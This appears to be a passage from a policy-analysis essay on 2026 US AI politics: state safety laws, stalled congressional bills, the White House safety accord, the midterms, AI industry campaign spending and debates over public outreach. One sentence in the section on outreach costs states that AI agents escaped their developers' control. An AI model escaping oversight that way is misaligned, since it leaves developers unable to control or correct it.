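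Rising public concern does not explain the first two laws well. Pew's measure of concern was no higher in 2025 than in 2023, and few voters ranked AI near the top of their priorities. Later laws were also easier to pass. Illinois could copy California, and Anthropic and OpenAI both supported its bill. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, justified it with recent events, including an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision to withhold its model Mythos. Public concern may still have helped by making the bill safe to support. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, which suggests that nobody there expected to lose votes over it.

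In Utah, voters' worry was not enough to pass a similar bill. A House committee approved it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Sponsoring the bill evidently did not ruin his political prospects, though the result doesn't show that it helped.

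Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled when the governor signed the replacement. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

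### What Congress did before the election

Congress had many bills to consider. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of the bills in the table, several of which followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Measure | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | Require audits and let the commerce secretary restrict development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in July |
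| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy, Republican) | Require a kill switch in advanced models | One senator blocked it on September 16 |
| Revised Senate safety bill (Thune and Cruz, Republicans; Klobuchar, Democrat) | Reportedly make companies legally responsible for mitigating harms from their models | No agreement by September 29 |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders, independent; Casar, Democrat) | Permanently ban developing and deploying it | Announced on September 3 |
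| Data center bill (Husted, Republican) | Have utility regulators consider charging large users for grid upgrades | Passed the House 417–3, but fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate |

The defeat of Kennedy's bill is little evidence of how many senators supported it, because he asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Rand Paul blocked it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy had warned of recursive self-improvement, and that Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. A conservative senator was using the safety advocates' vocabulary, and Paul agreed that the subject deserved study. That is a real change in awareness, but it did not produce a law. Two weeks later, a Republican objection also stopped Democrat Mark Warner's AI safety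 bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The congressional calendar also made a law less likely. The House left in mid-September, and Cruz said that without a deal his committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Concern peaked just as lawmakers went home to campaign, so nobody can tell whether they would have acted with two more months in session.

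Whether Congress passes a bill is also not enough to judge advocates' success, because a federal law could set them back. The Frontier Act as introduced would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the three state laws. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

### The White House accord

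On September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Fifteen days later he signed an accord on AI safety with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology.

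Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

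*Incumbent Advantage*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, objects that the companies already had all four kinds of control, and that the accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It also notes that the accord leaves out some of what the signatories had asked for in public, such as Amodei's call for a slower pace.

The timing suggests that public alarm, or the company heads' own warnings, pushed a reluctant president to respond. But he chose one of the least demanding responses available. It may have made a law less likely, since officials can now point to the accord when someone demands rules. Advocates can instead cite its line that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Which argument prevails will depend on the next Congress.

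### AI in the midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But in an October poll cited by the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, under 1% of respondents named them the most important issue in their vote for Congress.

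Both figures can be right, because a voter can call ten issues major but only one the most important. The exit poll question is therefore a weak test of whether AI changed anyone's vote. A Democrat who would never have voted Republican may sincerely say that data centers mattered a lot to her vote.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their area backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so for them the issue did not outweigh party.

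AI was plainly part of the campaign in some races. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both criticized data centers and beat Republican incumbents. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel won a House seat after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) present these wins as a warning to politicians who side with the industry.

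But Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. In CBS News exit polls (2026), voters who called the economy bad favored Democrats, and most voters thought that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was wrong. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare candidates who campaigned on it with similar candidates who didn't. If the first group gained 12 points on their party's previous result and the second gained 11, campaigning on AI would explain about one point. The state exit polls don't suggest a large effect of campaigning. In Ohio, where Brown made data centers a main theme, 55% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, compared with 53% in Mississippi.

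Ballot measures on data centers came closer to a direct vote on AI. Most of the restrictions passed, including 21 in Ohio. Because they concerned zoning, approvals and local bans, they are good evidence that people will vote against a data center nearby, but hardly any evidence of how voters view the risk of extinction from AI.

### What the money bought

The industry's main political network, Leading the Future, raised $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which favors more oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to counter the industry's spending. The table shows some of the races these groups entered.

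| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, House primary in New York | Over $8 million against him from Leading the Future's network | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, House primary | Over $1.6 million for her from a Public First committee | Won |
| Aaron Flint, House race in Montana | Over $500,000 for him from Leading the Future's network, over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
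| Darline Graham, Senate race in South Carolina | $4.8 million for her from a committee linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez, House race in California | Over $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Lost |

Bores had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law, and his defeat was the industry's most visible success, but he might have lost even without the advertisements. Overall win rates are no better evidence of what the spending achieved, because the committees chose which candidates to back. Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races but gave most of its money to candidates who already looked likely to win, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

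The advertisements are more revealing for what they left out. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about whatever voters cared about, such as immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Its advertisement for a Texas Republican praised "American technology investment" and the race with China. Groups on the other side also ran generic advertisements. One linked to Anthropic or OpenAI praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026).

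So this money was more useful as a warning to legislators who might regulate AI, and most of it wasn't spent on changing what voters think about AI. The threat seems to have weakened as the public turned against the industry. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of campaign records by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Brockman also backed out of giving another $25 million in September. If public concern makes legislators less afraid of industry money, persuasion has a benefit that polls of voters wouldn't measure. The networks could also have pulled back to save money because they expected a Democratic wave.

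### How much a few outcomes can prove

Three state laws, one accord and one election are very little evidence. Suppose each of the 50 states had a 4% chance of passing a frontier AI law by the end of 2026 without public concern, and an 8% chance with it. If the states decided independently, the probability of exactly three laws would be about 18% without concern and 20% with it. The number of laws so far would therefore barely help us tell whether public concern had doubled each state's chance or had no effect. In reality the states copied one another, so the three laws provide even less information.

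The Illinois law passed with OpenAI's endorsement, and the Utah bill died after a letter from the White House. Both cases suggest that the views of a few powerful actors mattered more in 2026 than the exact level of public support. Public support may still have helped, because OpenAI might have fought harder in a state where voters didn't care.

The new Congress will provide a better test. Researchers could record each member's position on the Frontier Act now, then check whether members from districts where voters care more about AI move further toward regulation over the next year than others in their party. If advocates ran their campaigns in randomly chosen districts, comparing those districts with the rest would also show whether persuasion caused the shift.

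### Leicht's case against salience

In his May 2026 essay *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, disputes advocates' usual assumption that lawmakers would write better AI rules if voters cared more about AI. He thinks that once an issue becomes highly salient, policy depends more on the public's general mood than on the merits. He expects voters to blame AI for unemployment whatever caused it, and politicians to fit AI into fights they were already having. Bernie Sanders, a critic of corporations, thus ends up supporting a pause, while Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, attacks AI labs.

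Leicht thinks public pressure suits some AI policies better than others. Paying large sums to displaced workers would need public pressure, and even a rough version would help. Frontier safety rules and international treaties need precision, and he thinks a clumsy version could be worse than nothing. For example, heavy restrictions on releasing models might lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where outsiders know less about them. He would have officials, companies and safety experts settle such rules quietly. Where an issue is going to attract public attention anyway, he would prepare workable policies for politicians to adopt when they need them.

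The data center bill fits his account well. Nearly everyone in the House voted for it. But Husted was running for reelection, and his opponent's side had labeled him the "face of data centers". According to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026), Senate Democrats considered the bill too weak and knew that passing it might help him. Both parties wanted to be seen acting on electricity prices, and the bill failed in the Senate as a result. The Illinois safety bill, by contrast, passed its legislature in May, before the summer's incidents and the September warnings.

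Bills also stall when few voters are paying attention. Thune and Klobuchar first introduced their Senate bill in 2023, and it was still not law when senators revived it amid the alarm of 2026. The Utah bill died without most Americans hearing of it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued from the history of corporate takeover rules that business usually gets its way on issues that voters ignore. If he is right, keeping public attention off AI would help the companies that want the weakest rules.

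Leicht anticipates this objection. He accepts that advocates have good reason to go to the public if companies block every compromise, and he warns companies that blocking compromise will get them worse laws. He also argues that AI safety differs from the fight against tobacco because its advocates have money and access of their own. OpenAI's support for the Illinois law fits his view, but its president's donations to Leading the Future do not.

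Other advocates welcome general hostility to AI, even when it is about art or water. They point out that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, so it can slow AI down without a well-drafted law. Public hostility may also encourage insiders to speak out, because they can expect a sympathetic hearing, and lead companies to make public promises that critics can later hold them to.

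The best evidence for this comes from attempts to stop states from regulating AI. Leicht himself credits the defeat of proposed federal moratoriums to a loose coalition that ranged from Nashville artists to people afraid of extinction. Such groups can oppose a measure together even if they agree on nothing else. Since December 2025 the administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but Congress has not passed a statute.

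Hostility to AI is less useful for deciding what the rules should be. Many critics think AI is a scam, so they would have no reason to support limits on superintelligence. Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centers as a convenient proxy for wider arguments, including those about billionaires and inequality. Local bans on data centers may also move construction rather than prevent it. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centers in Malaysia.

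Much therefore depends on how bad an imprecise law would be. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely within a few years may, as Leicht acknowledges, prefer a crude restriction to a careful rule that arrives too late, but those who think there is time should worry more about a bad law that proves hard to repeal.

### What outreach might cost

Party division is the best-documented risk. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI in late 2025 (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*), but they have since moved apart, and in November voters who called AI a major factor leaned Democratic. This matters because Democrats, with 56 senators, need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

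It is less clear that advocates caused the division, since Trump's embrace of the industry may have been enough to cause it. Republicans such as Kennedy, Obernolte and Fiefia have also sponsored some of the main bills. Advocates can limit the division by finding Republicans to make their case, but a message that works by linking AI to Trump's donors will probably deepen it.

Urgent warnings can also lose credibility over time. In 2023, some people who took the danger seriously were already uneasy about how urgent the public warnings sounded. They feared that if dangerous AI took decades to arrive, the warnings would look foolish by 2028, and officials who had once risked their reputations would refuse to do so again when the danger became real. They suggested saying plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive.

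So far, events have damaged the credibility of the warnings less than some people feared. AI kept improving quickly, and AI agents did escape their developers' control. But each new deadline puts that credibility at risk again. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone within a decade. If it doesn't, many people will remember a failed prediction, even though Coxon said only that it could happen. Advocates probably lose little by leaving dates out, since earlier deadlines for job losses did not generally make people more worried in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

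Publicity might also speed up the race, because warnings that AI could overpower humanity can also convince investors and generals that it is worth having. The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety, and the two companies now lead the industry. But that example involves a few insiders rather than the public. The argument was also stronger in 2014. By 2026, technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and their investors would have learned little from another video about extinction.

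Organized opponents will answer any successful campaign. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. It wants Congress to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. Other opponents repeat David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, which the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has also made. The charge could hurt advocates more than cheerful advertisements do, because it turns the public's distrust of AI companies against the people at those companies who warn about the danger.

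Neither kind of message had clearly won by the end of 2026. Only about a quarter of Americans saw the company leaders' warnings as marketing, and in the May 2024 experiment good news about AI did not detectably reduce support for regulation. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that Republicans' main argument, that America must beat China, "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. Her account is only suggestive, because she was explaining a defeat that had many causes.

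Critics also accuse advocates of manufacturing the opinion they report. In *Polling as Propaganda*, ITIF, a think tank that sees much of the case against AI as anti-technology populism, attacks a survey by Blue Rose Research. In one question, respondents chose between helping American workers, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and helping the companies, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. The survey also measured how far voters moved toward Democrats in response to an advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

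ITIF is right that the question pushes people toward one answer, because someone who thinks AI will benefit both workers and companies has no answer to choose. Its complaint about emphasis is weaker. ITIF would have led with the finding that Americans were split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic, rather than the finding that 69% thought superintelligence, which ITIF calls science fiction, would be mostly harmful. But people can be hopeful about the AI they use and still fear superintelligence, and a poll about regulation needs to ask about both.

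University and news pollsters have also found support for safety rules using other questions, so the evidence for that support does not depend on this survey. But citing a loaded poll could hurt an advocate's credibility with a legislator who reads the questionnaire, particularly a Republican who learns that the poll was meant to help Democrats win.
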